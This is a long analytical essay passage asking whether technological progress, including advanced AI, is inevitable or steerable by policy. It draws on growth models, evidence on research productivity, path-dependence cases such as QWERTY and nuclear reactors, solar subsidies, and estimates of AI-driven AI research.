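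Japan's neglect lasted as long as no strong outsider pressed the country, and ended quickly when one did. But one case cannot show that outside pressure always has this effect, and Qing China faced similar threats from the same powers, yet its economy began to change fundamentally about three decades later than Japan's. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng argue that geopolitical concerns decisively shaped this divergence, alongside the technology, trade and population that economic historians usually stress. Their argument supports Dafoe's emphasis on military rivalry. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, start from the neorealist school of international relations, which expects states to respond to threats by building up their power or finding allies. To succeed, a state needs a bureaucracy that can raise enough resources for a formidable army, and they argue that states are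 not equally able to modernise.

China suffered for its delay, as supporters of the competition view can point out. But this makes the view consistent with both the country that adapted and the country that did not. It is worth knowing that slow states suffer, but an observer in 1850 could not have used the view to predict which of the two would be slow, or that the difference would be about thirty years.

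### Whether states could learn to act together

Kulveit's reply to Mechanize addresses the part of the argument that the game isolates. He thinks humanity may become better at acting together, and he expects the outcome to depend on a race between two groups. One is building AI that strengthens human control and coordination technology (tools that help people reach and keep agreements). The other is developing systems that would make human labour worthless. In terms of the game, the first group is trying to supply the penalty before the second makes the prize for adopting too large.

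In the discussion under Kulveit's reply, a 2023 comment by Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize essay's three authors, came up. In it, Barnett described a gradual loss of human control to AI systems. He was somewhat hopeful because people could use AI to foresee the loss and ask what to do about it, but he also thought it plausible that they would fail to take the necessary steps. Barnett answered that he still largely agreed with the comment, although he now says he would not object if people handed over power willingly and by legal means. He and Kulveit therefore disagree partly about what people should want, and an account of competition cannot settle that question.

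The main counter-reply is that no higher authority can restrain competition among the great powers, whereas a shogun could discipline his lords and a court can fine a paintmaker. Groups that refuse technology and prosper usually live under somebody else's protection. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, cites the Amish, who have resisted the incentives of the modern world, but they live in the United States and don't have to supply its army. The essay concedes that in a feudal age stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society.

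On this view, people can still influence how a change happens even when they can't prevent it. Britain was bound to lose its empire, on this account, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. If competition does force societies to adopt advanced AI, what they do in the years beforehand and the laws in place when it arrives could similarly affect how the transition goes.

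Rivals can also do some of the enforcement themselves. Suppose the two states play the original game every year, with no outside penalty, and each threatens to adopt permanently if the other ever adopts. A state that cheats gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If it discounts payoffs by a factor of δ for each year of delay, restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good whenever δ is one third or more, and most governments probably value next year more than that. Nuclear rivals have relied on threats of this kind.

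The threat works only if the other state can still respond. If the first adopter gains a lead that its rival can never close, it collects 4 every year, and restraint is the worse choice however patient the state is. Whether the threat works therefore depends on practical facts, such as how soon a rival would notice and how long the technology takes to become decisive. Inspectors who report once a year would be little help against a weapon that a state could build and use in three months.

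## The view that growth is the sum of human work

States considering holding back a technology need to know how soon it would otherwise arrive. Most economists who study growth would estimate this from the amount of work that goes into research. For more than thirty years, though, the standard model of economic growth left research out.

### From Solow's remainder to Romer's researchers

Robert Solow's 1956 model explains a country's output by its machines, its labour and its level of technology, which economists write as A. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Therefore, output per worker can keep growing in the long run only if A does, and Solow took the growth of A as given. He knew that technical change might have causes within the economy, as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* points out, but he didn't model them.

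A year later he estimated how much of American growth had come from A. Nobody can observe A directly, so he calculated it as a remainder. Suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year and machinery per hour by 1%, and the owners of machinery receive a third of national income. The extra machinery then accounts for about 0.33 percentage points of the growth, and the other 1.67 points count as technical change. Solow found that output per hour in the private, non-farm US economy had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed about seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to extra capital.

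The remainder is the growth in measured output that added machines and hours don't account for. It includes the effects of inventions, better schooling, better management and mistakes in the data. Solow's estimate made technology look very important but left it unexplained, and the remainder would have been the same size if paid engineers had made every improvement.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, firms pay for research because a patented design can earn a profit. Unlike a machine, a design can be used by any number of people at once, so each new design also helps later researchers. In the usual form of the model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, 2,000 produce 4%, and they can sustain it indefinitely. In the model, a government that permanently subsidised research would permanently raise the growth rate.

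Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this doesn't fit the record. American research effort had grown enormously during the twentieth century while the growth rate had stayed roughly level. He kept Romer's researchers but allowed each advance to make the next one harder. We can write his version as:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of technology, the proportion by which A rises in a year.
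- A is the level of technology.
- S is research effort, measured in researchers or in the spending that would hire them.
- α is a constant for how productive research is in general. (It has nothing to do with the αᵢ in the model of goods that combine.)
- λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
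- β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0, it never does, and with λ at 1 we are back to Romer. If β is 3, doubling A cuts the growth that a given team can produce to an eighth.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The steady growth rate of technology is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. It depends on how fast effort is growing, not on how large it is.

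In Jones's model, all technological progress comes from human work, but science policy can't permanently change its rate. A country can't employ more than all of its people as researchers, so in the very long run research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Science policy can still change how advanced technology is by a given date, which may be enough for a safety planner.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

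Economists who preferred Romer's equation replied to Jones that research might be as productive as ever within each field, with the growing number of researchers spread over more fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested this by measuring research productivity within individual fields. They divided a measure of each field's progress, such as the yearly growth in crop yields, by the effective number of researchers. For the economy as a whole, they calculated that number by dividing spending on research and similar work by the pay of highly educated workers. If the reply to Jones was right, research productivity within each field should have stayed constant.

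| What they measured | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Number of transistors on a computer chip | 6.8% |
| Seed yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about the same as for seeds |
| Individual US firms | about 10% |
| The US economy as a whole, since the 1930s | just over 5% |

Moore's law is the best-known case in the study by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. This took a huge and growing research effort, even though the trend looks automatic. The industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up the pace as it had in the early 1970s. The study also found that across the whole US economy, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a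 factor of 41. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, mentions a later study that used the same method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity.

Bloom and his co-authors measure progress in percentages, which affects what "harder" means. Suppose each researcher adds the same fixed amount to A every year. Most people wouldn't say that research had become harder, but the fixed amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so research productivity falls by this measure. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that in some ways a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Fixed additions correspond to a β of 1 in the research equation, but the data point to a higher β. According to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the published study puts λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy,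 so β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, and still about 1.6 if λ is 0.5.

People also disagree about why research productivity fell. Bloom and his co-authors suggest that research gets harder as it advances. They cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing, as we would expect if each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* disputes that the cause lies in ideas themselves. If funders had instead become more cautious, or researchers had to spend more time on paperwork, α would have fallen over time, and the statistics could look much the same. People could reverse that kind of decline. The evidence from several countries and from fields as different as wheat and microchips makes a purely American explanation less likely, but it doesn't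 rule out a change in research institutions everywhere.

### What a change in effort does to the date

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, close to the estimate for the US economy, and research effort has been growing by 4% a year for a long time. Technology then grows by 4%/3, or about 1.33% a year. The table compares three futures, with today's level of technology set at 1.

| Research effort | Growth rate after 50 years | Level of technology after 50 years | Years behind after 50 years |
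|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 4% | 1.33% | 1.95 | 0 |
| Halves today, then grows at 4% again | 1.17% | 1.61 | about 14 |
| Stays at today's level | 0.44% | 1.44 | about 22 |

If effort merely stops growing, the same number of researchers face increasingly hard problems. The growth rate falls to a third of what it was, and progress falls further and further behind its earlier trend.

If effort halves once and then resumes its old growth, the growth rate of technology halves at first and gradually recovers. Technology is about four and a half years behind after ten years, and the delay eventually settles at about 17 years, which is how long effort growing by 4% a year takes to double and return to its level before the cut. The final delay depends only on how fast effort grows, not on β.

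In a field where effort triples every year, the same halving would delay progress by only seven or eight months. A one-off cut should therefore delay a young, fast-growing field much less than the experience of older fields would suggest, and limiting the growth of effort would slow the field more than a one-off cut would.

A cut in research effort also has to last if it is to cause a lasting delay. Suppose that effort halves for ten years and then jumps back to where it would have been. Technology is then four and a half years behind, but forty years later it is less than one year behind. The gap shrinks because the easier discoveries are still there, and the returning researchers make them quickly.

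### Why it matters that people do the work

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a broader argument about human agency, most fully in his essays for *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. He argues that people bring about progress through choice and effort, so it is neither automatic nor inevitable, and that progress in turn gives them more choices. He attributes part of the slowdown in recent decades to other human choices, such as heavier regulation and more centralised research funding. In terms of the equation, he thinks people determine α as well as S.

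Crawford's position is partly moral, since he wants people to take responsibility for progress. But it also implies that progress falters when people stop working at it, which can be checked.

Dan Wang, who writes about technology and industry, describes one way this happens. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, he divides technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, which is practical experience that is hard to write down. Someone who has never cooked will probably make a poor dinner even with a well-equipped kitchen and a detailed recipe. Likewise, a company with enough money can buy the machines for making computer chips, but without experienced staff it is likely to use them badly. Wang thinks that technology ultimately progresses because people deepen their process knowledge, and that new tools are evidence of this.

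When a factory closes and its staff scatter, their knowledge is lost. American manufacturing employment had fallen from nearly 20 million in 1979 to about 12 million when Wang wrote. He links the departure of so many firms to the country's weak position in industrial robots, where the most advanced suppliers are in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Engineers who never see a production line struggle to design machines for one. By contrast, caretakers at the Ise Grand Shrine in Japan have torn down and rebuilt the wooden building every twenty years for 1,200 years, which is how each generation teaches the next to build it.

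If Wang is right, the equation is too simple in one respect: it never lets A fall, but a society could lose some of its technology by neglecting it. This would make a long pause more effective than the example above suggests, because the researchers who returned after ten years would include fewer of the people who knew how things worked. It would also make a mistaken pause harder to reverse. How much Wang's point matters depends on the field. Someone can copy a piece of software in seconds, while a chip factory may depend on thousands of people who have worked there for years.

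### Whether anyone can steer a sum

Total research effort, like the price of flour, results from far more decisions than any one person controls, so a sceptic could accept everything so far and still say that it changes nothing. But the equation can be used to estimate how much a single actor can do. If a laboratory that does 1% of the research in a field closes, and effort otherwise keeps growing by 4% a year, the field ends up about three months behind. If a group of governments that together fund 30% of the research stop paying for it, the field ends up almost nine years behind. Both figures assume that nobody else hires the people who lose their jobs, and there is no delay if others hire all of them.

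Governments change research effort all the time by funding universities, taxing companies, granting visas to scientists or forbidding certain experiments. They can also pursue differential technological development without changing the total effort, for example by moving researchers from making viruses more infectious to developing vaccines.

The sceptic has a better argument if she asks why S is as large as it is. Companies pay for research because they expect it to be profitable, and states pay for some of it because they fear their rivals. The research equation takes S as given, much as Solow took A as given. If competition determines S, then counting researchers measures the pressure of competition without showing that people can resist it. A planner can use the equation to estimate what a cut in effort would achieve, but she needs to know something about politics to judge whether anyone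 will make that cut.

### When machines do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. If machines did it, progress would still be the sum of the work put into it, but research effort would depend partly on A itself rather than on the number of people, because better technology would mean more and better machine researchers.

If S grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is greater than β, growth accelerates, because each advance adds more research effort than the growing difficulty takes away. With λ at 1 and β at a half, for example, growth is twice as fast once A has quadrupled. When λ and β are equal, growth stays constant, and when β is greater, growth slows. With λ at 1 and β at 3, doubling both the technology and the number of researchers cuts the growth rate to a quarter. With these values, a machine workforce that grew only in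 proportion to technology would produce less growth than a human workforce growing by 4% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who later wrote the Mechanize essay with Barnett, nevertheless argue that machine labour would probably bring accelerating growth. They also take into account that a richer economy can build more machines. Let b stand for how strongly output responds to capital, which in their model includes the machines that replace workers. If the economy doubles its capital and its research effort, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/β), and output by a factor of 2^(λ/β + b). If λ/β + b is greater than 1, output more than doubles, which is enough to more than double capital and research effort again. With λ/β at 0.32, this requires b to be greater than 0.68. They think b could well be 1, since a second set of factories and workers should produce as much as the first. They give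 about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth, meaning at least 30% a year, by the end of the century.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) replies to this argument by citing falling research productivity as a reason for doubt, because the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to sustain constant growth. This alone doesn't refute Erdil and Besiroglu, who took their figure of 0.32 from the same study as the 13-year estimate. The reply is stronger where it questions whether the 0.32 figure would hold. Economists estimated it from a period when research effort was growing by about 4% a year, and nobody knows what would happen if effort grew a thousandfold in a decade. Output also has to be valuable to someone, and people would increasingly want the things that remained hard to produce.

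The disagreement comes from two simple models of what has driven growth so far. In one, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so once machines think better than people, the economy could double within months or weeks. In the other, thinking is one of many bottlenecks, along with energy, factories, instruments and materials, and growth continues roughly on its present course even when machines outperform people at nearly every mental task.

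Supporters of the model with many bottlenecks point out that people 20,000 years ago had brains about as good as ours, and that mostly their tools and culture have changed since. They add that computers have been far better than people at some mental tasks for decades, yet average growth in the world economy fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The mathematician I.J. Good was assuming something close to the other model when he wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would certainly lead to an "intelligence explosion".

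Slowing growth is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a research project has ten equally long steps, and machines make one of them instantaneous. The project then takes 90% as long as before. When machines have taken over nine steps, it takes 10% as long, and when they take over the last one, it takes no time. We would therefore expect decades of small effects before a large one. But a single step that machines cannot speed up would limit the gains. If the tenth step is a five-year clinical trial, the project will always take at least five years.

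### Evidence from AI research

Research by machines has gone furthest in artificial intelligence, so that field offers the best current test. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) applied Jones's model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. They asked under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

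One estimate puts λ/β for AI at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and chips that go into it. That is three times the figure for the US economy. With a ratio of 1, growth is exactly on the border between slowing down and accelerating if research effort rises in proportion to A. Whether growth slows down or accelerates then depends on how much a better AI model adds to research effort.

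To measure this, Cunningham and his co-authors used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% for each point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than its predecessor from February 2025. The highest estimate they consider is that Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, or about 9% for each point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would add less than 50% to research effort. That would speed up progress, but not enough to keep it accelerating.

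The gap is too small to be reassuring. The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own estimates and is probably too high, so the true value is probably lower. But 9% is also an average over a period in which the models became much more useful. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been about 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect has been increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

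Companies' reports of their own progress suggest the same, although they mostly measure how much work the machines do rather than how much they discover. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published earlier that year, describes how Claude's part in its own development grew from short snippets of code to entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

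OpenAI's spending on coding agents for the median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026). That is a large increase in effort, but it doesn't show what the company got for the money.

A controlled test gave a more modest result. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had reached a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. Each 1% of extra speed had taken about 16 hours of human work, a figure METR considers very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models the same problem and up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that they have made only small contributions so far. The models had a hard starting point because people had already found most of the improvements.

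Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents with a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers have noticed that the agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new model may bring a burst of quick improvements that could look like the start of a sustained acceleration, then leave the harder improvements to people. Someone judging by the speed of progress alone could also miss a sustained acceleration as it begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1.

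Other inputs may limit the feedback. Developers need computing power to test new ideas, and some improvements help only in very large models, so better algorithms may help little until someone builds more data centres. Cunningham and his co-authors also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other stage.

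These limits matter for control because people decide whether to provide the missing inputs. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and his co-authors cite. As long as machine researchers need more chips and electricity for further progress, governments can limit research effort by limiting the supply of both, and a data centre is easier to find than a thousand scientists. But if better algorithms alone could keep progress accelerating, the chips already in use would suffice, and a government that wanted to slow progress would have to restrict how owners used those chips.

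## The view that technology could have taken other paths

The research equation gives technology a single level, A, so economists can use it to estimate how fast technology advances but not what people build. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution had to produce the living things it did. He imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant moment, erasing everything that had happened since, and letting it run again. He thought evolution would follow a radically different course each time, because a slight, apparently unimportant early change would alter everything after it.

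In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy applies the experiment to technology. He imagines a parallel world whose history departs from ours shortly after *Homo sapiens* evolved, and asks whether its people would have had steam engines, cars and computers by 2022, or machines that worked on principles alien to us. He asks partly to find out how well governments can expect to steer innovation.

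Clancy first argues for strong path dependence, the tendency of early steps to fix later ones. Like Felin and Singell, he thinks existing technologies can be combined in far too many ways for anyone to try them all. People explore the combinations haphazardly and miss many. Of the options they find, a few get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it because success attracts more users and more research.

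He then argues that this has limits. The number of possible technologies may be enormous while the number of useful ones is small. People can also discover the same facts about nature by many routes. For example, they can arrive at the laws of electricity by starting from either magnets or batteries. And human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead and compare options.

He concludes that people can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms would eventually appear in some form. This is close to Kelly's view that only the general type of an invention is inevitable.

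### How an early lead becomes permanent

Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball without looking, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from a half to two thirds. The first draw moves the share of red by about 17 percentage points, but the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that differs from run to run. It could be 10% red in one run and 80% in the next, and every final share is equally likely.

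Someone who knew the rules perfectly could predict that the shares would settle, but not at what values, because those depend mostly on the first few draws.

In this urn, the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the number of balls of that colour, but the feedback can also be stronger. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) describes models in which the chance is proportional to m^α, where m is the number of balls of a colour and α is the strength of the feedback. If an urn has two red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is two thirds when α is 1 and four fifths when α is 2. Whenever α is above 1 and balls arrive one at a time, one colour eventually gets every new ball. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* explains that the shares even out when α is below 1. Sidorova also studied balls that arrive in growing batches. With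 α above 1, one colour still ends up with nearly all the balls, but if the batches grow fast enough, the other keeps gaining some. A fast-growing market might similarly leave a few customers for the loser.

The urn model doesn't explain why customers would follow the leader, and, as *History Matters* points out, it leaves out deliberate moves such as a firm cutting its price to win customers. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur gave a reason for customers to follow the leader. Many technologies have increasing returns, meaning they become more valuable as more people adopt them, because experience leads to better versions.

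Suppose half of all buyers value engine A at 10 and engine B at 8, while the other half value them the other way round. Each sale adds 0.1 to the value of that engine for later buyers. At first people follow their own tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each sale, like a series of coin tosses. But once A is 21 sales ahead, its value has risen by 2.1 more than B's, and from then on everybody buys A, including people who started out preferring B. One of the engines reaches this lead after 441 sales on average, and the order in which customers arrive determines which one. Arthur called such facts "historical small events," meaning events outside the observer's knowledge, though they may have causes of their own.

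Without the improvements, each buyer would always follow her own taste. The effects of chance would average out, and each engine would end up with half the market.

Increasing returns can also lead sensible people to a poor result. Suppose everyone values technology A at 10 and technology B at 9, and each sale adds 0.1 to the value of A or 0.3 to the value of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses it too. After 100 sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 39 if the same people had bought it. At the start, a government could have moved the market to B by paying the first four buyers a little over 2.2 units in total. After 100 sales, it would have to pay 37 buyers more than 207. Steering early is far cheaper, but someone must know that B will improve faster before either technology has been used much.

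Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that a market's tendency to lock in to one technology can be stronger when buyers rationally anticipate what later buyers will choose.

Many technologies don't behave like this. Arthur noted that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. He expected most ways of generating power to share the market for similar reasons. Two types of spinning machine shared the cotton industry into the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Even with increasing returns, two technologies can coexist if both stop improving before either is far enough ahead to displace the other.

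Arthur's most interesting historical case is the car. Steam and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and petrol gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional engine and cost no more to fuel. But the steam engine in the study was only a paper design, while millions of people had tested the conventional engine on the road. The evidence shows that steam was a serious rival, but it doesn't show that steam would have won with equal investment.

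### Keyboards and reactors

Economists have argued most about the typewriter. In 1873 Christopher Sholes created the QWERTY layout by rearranging the keys of his machine so that its typing bars would jam less often. Typists learned the layout, so employers bought machines that used it, and schools therefore taught it. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David presented QWERTY as an example of how accidents early in an industry's history can determine its standards. The story appealed to people partly because supporters of a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, reported that it was much faster.

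The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis answered in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Some of it came from Dvorak himself, who was probably also involved in a wartime US Navy trial that favoured his design. In a government trial in the 1950s, typists who retrained on his keyboard did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also reserve "lock-in" for cases where people keep using something inferior even though they know of a better option and could switch fairly cheaply. Such cases should be rare, since somebody could usually make money by organising the switch.

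In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as one whose long-run outcome depends on its own history, and replies to critics that inefficiency was never part of the concept. He also rejects their comparison with chaos theory, in which everything follows from tiny differences at the start, because path dependence concerns chance events along the way.

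Liebowitz and Margolis weakened the claim that QWERTY was a costly mistake, but nobody has shown that the letters had to be in that order. If many layouts are about equally fast, one can become standard by accident without doing much harm. However, Liebowitz and Margolis considered only whether buyers could have had a better product, and two products can serve their buyers equally well while one is more dangerous to everyone else.

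Nuclear reactors are a more relevant example for planners. Most of the world's power reactors are light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. In a 1990 article, the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water won largely because of an early head start, and that it may not have been the best choice for producing electricity. Britain and France had begun with gas-cooled reactors and Canada with heavy water. The US Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the first large American civilian power station, at Shippingport, grew out of that programme. American manufacturers then had a lead in experience, which they extended by offering reactors at low fixed prices.

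The later record of the rival designs gives some reason for doubt. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. Britain persisted with an improved gas-cooled reactor, but the first such station it ordered, in 1965, did not produce power until 1983. Defenders of light water can reasonably take this as a sign that it was more practical. Cowan's supporters can answer that the other designs never had as much money and practice behind them. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran successfully for decades, so light water was not the only workable option. The case is good evidence that a military decision influenced which reactor spread, but weaker evidence that this reactor was inferior.

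### Who decides whether a machine works

In Arthur's model, buyers already know what they want from an engine. Sociologists of technology ask how people come to agree on what a machine is for. In a 1984 article, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycles of the late nineteenth century, including the high-wheeler, whose rider sat above an enormous front wheel and could easily pitch over it. Young men admired it because it took nerve to ride, but many women and older men considered it unsafe, so the groups disagreed about whether it was a success.

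The purpose of the air tyre changed in a similar way. John Boyd Dunlop designed his 1888 tyres to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, with air tyres and a chain driving the back wheel, then satisfied both cautious riders and those who wanted speed, and it replaced the high-wheeler in the 1890s.

Pinch and Bijker show that the bicycle's early history was a dispute among people with different aims. Historians miss this if they start from the winning design and treat the others as steps towards it. But the bicycle is weak evidence that technology could have taken a permanently different path. Nearly everybody adopted the same basic layout within a few years, and most bicycles still have it, so Kelly could cite the case in support of his own view.

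Household refrigerators are a better example. Some models of the 1920s ran on a gas flame and had almost no moving parts. Electric models became standard in kitchens with the help of large manufacturers and power companies, which had far more money to develop and advertise them. Gas refrigerators still work well enough that people use them in caravans.

The historian Thomas Hughes combined these findings in his idea of technological momentum. People can shape a young technical system fairly easily. As it grows, companies invest in equipment that fits it, engineers build careers on it and legislators write laws around it. It then shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes compared electricity supply in several cities before the First World War. The physics was the same in Berlin and London, but Berlin relied on a few large power stations while London had dozens of small suppliers with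 incompatible equipment, mainly because local authorities guarded their powers. Momentum made the London arrangement hard to change, but Parliament eventually overcame it by creating a national grid in the 1920s.

If Hughes is right, the social and determinist views of technology describe the same system at different ages. People who think a mature technology is beyond control may be observing it long after it was easiest to influence. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warns that people who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use a technology may abandon that responsibility because they see no point in fighting the inevitable.

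### Evidence from older societies

Most of these cases come from two centuries and a handful of rich countries. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas proposes drawing on a much wider range of societies. His examples include Pacific island navigators, who made charts from sticks, and Cahokia, a large and complex Native American society without writing.

Maas warns against dismissing such places because they weren't "real" technological civilisations. If historians define a civilisation as a society with writing, stone monuments and a bureaucracy, the finding that all civilisations developed these things is circular. The historical record also favours durable materials. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. A historian who judged societies by their ruins would see stone temples and no trace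 of the towers.

The most serious objection comes from Heilbroner, who argues that industrial societies differ because markets push their technology in a particular direction. Maas replies that scholars don't agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution. If coal caused it, the relevant earlier choices were mainly about mining, but if the exchange of ideas did, the printing press matters more. Until scholars settle this, nobody can say which older societies were on the path to industry.

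This answers those who would discard the older cases entirely, but it doesn't fully answer Heilbroner, because his objection doesn't depend on how industry began. People on an isolated island could keep an unusual method of navigation for centuries if no rival arrived with a better one. A factory owner today hears about a cheaper method within months, and so do her competitors. Older societies are therefore good evidence that more than one workable solution often exists, but poor evidence that several would survive side by side in a world as connected as ours.

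### Whether solar power shows that people can steer

So far, most of the influences on technology have been accidents or side effects of other aims, but governments deliberately backed solar power for decades. Drago cites renewable energy as one of the most profound examples of differential technological development. He says investors and governments supported it while it could not pay for itself, and that it can now compete with fossil fuels on cost.

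His account leaves out most of the details. From 1958, the American space programme bought solar cells for satellites, when the cells were far too expensive to use on the ground. After the oil crisis of 1973, several governments paid for solar research. Japan began to subsidise household solar panels in the 1990s, and a German law passed in 2000 guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers built large factories, at first mainly to supply Europe.

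The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, dropping by roughly a fifth each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. Larger factories, better cells and cheaper silicon all contributed. Part of this relationship exists because people buy more panels when the price falls, but subsidies could start the cycle of rising production and falling prices when hardly anyone would have bought panels otherwise.

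If the price falls by a fifth each time total capacity doubles, a 90% fall takes a little over ten doublings. That is about 21 years if capacity grows by 40% a year, but about 75 years if it grows by 10% a year because only satellite operators and remote farms are buying. The real pattern was less regular, but the example shows how a subsidy could bring cheap solar power forward by half a century.

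Drago overstates the change when he writes that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. That figure is closer to their share of generating capacity. They produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, and much of that came from dams.

The evidence that policy made solar panels cheap sooner is much stronger than the evidence that they would never have become cheap without it. Bell Laboratories had demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, and somebody would probably have made it cheap eventually. Nuclear power might have become so cheap in the meantime that few people wanted solar panels, but there is no way to test this. Even if policy changed only the date, the difference matters a great deal. Much of the carbon dioxide from coal burned during a fifty-year delay would stay in the air for centuries, so the climate could be very different even if people eventually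 installed the same panels.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can restrain nuclear energy because coal, gas and other substitutes do nearly the same job, and that restraint fails when a technology offers something irreplaceable. Solar power shows that governments can sometimes help create a substitute. A technology that looks irreplaceable today may be easier to give up after twenty years of funding an alternative.

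### Technology or its use

Drago offers several other examples against Mechanize. In another reply, Ilija Lichkovski argues that a few people and moments have an outsized influence on history, so small differences accumulate and technological histories diverge. Many of Drago's and Lichkovski's examples concern what people did with a technology, not whether they could invent it.

| Example | Who cites it | What happened |
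|---|---|---|
| The wheel in Mesoamerica | Drago | People put wheels on toys but not on carts |
| Roman concrete | Drago | People lost the method for nearly two thousand years |
| The Apollo programme | Drago | A government paid for technology long before a market would have |
| A Soviet missile alarm in 1983 | Lichkovski | The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged it to be false |
| Movable type | Lichkovski | Chinese printers had it first, but it had larger effects in Europe |
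| High-speed rail in California | Lichkovski | A state struggled to build something technically possible |

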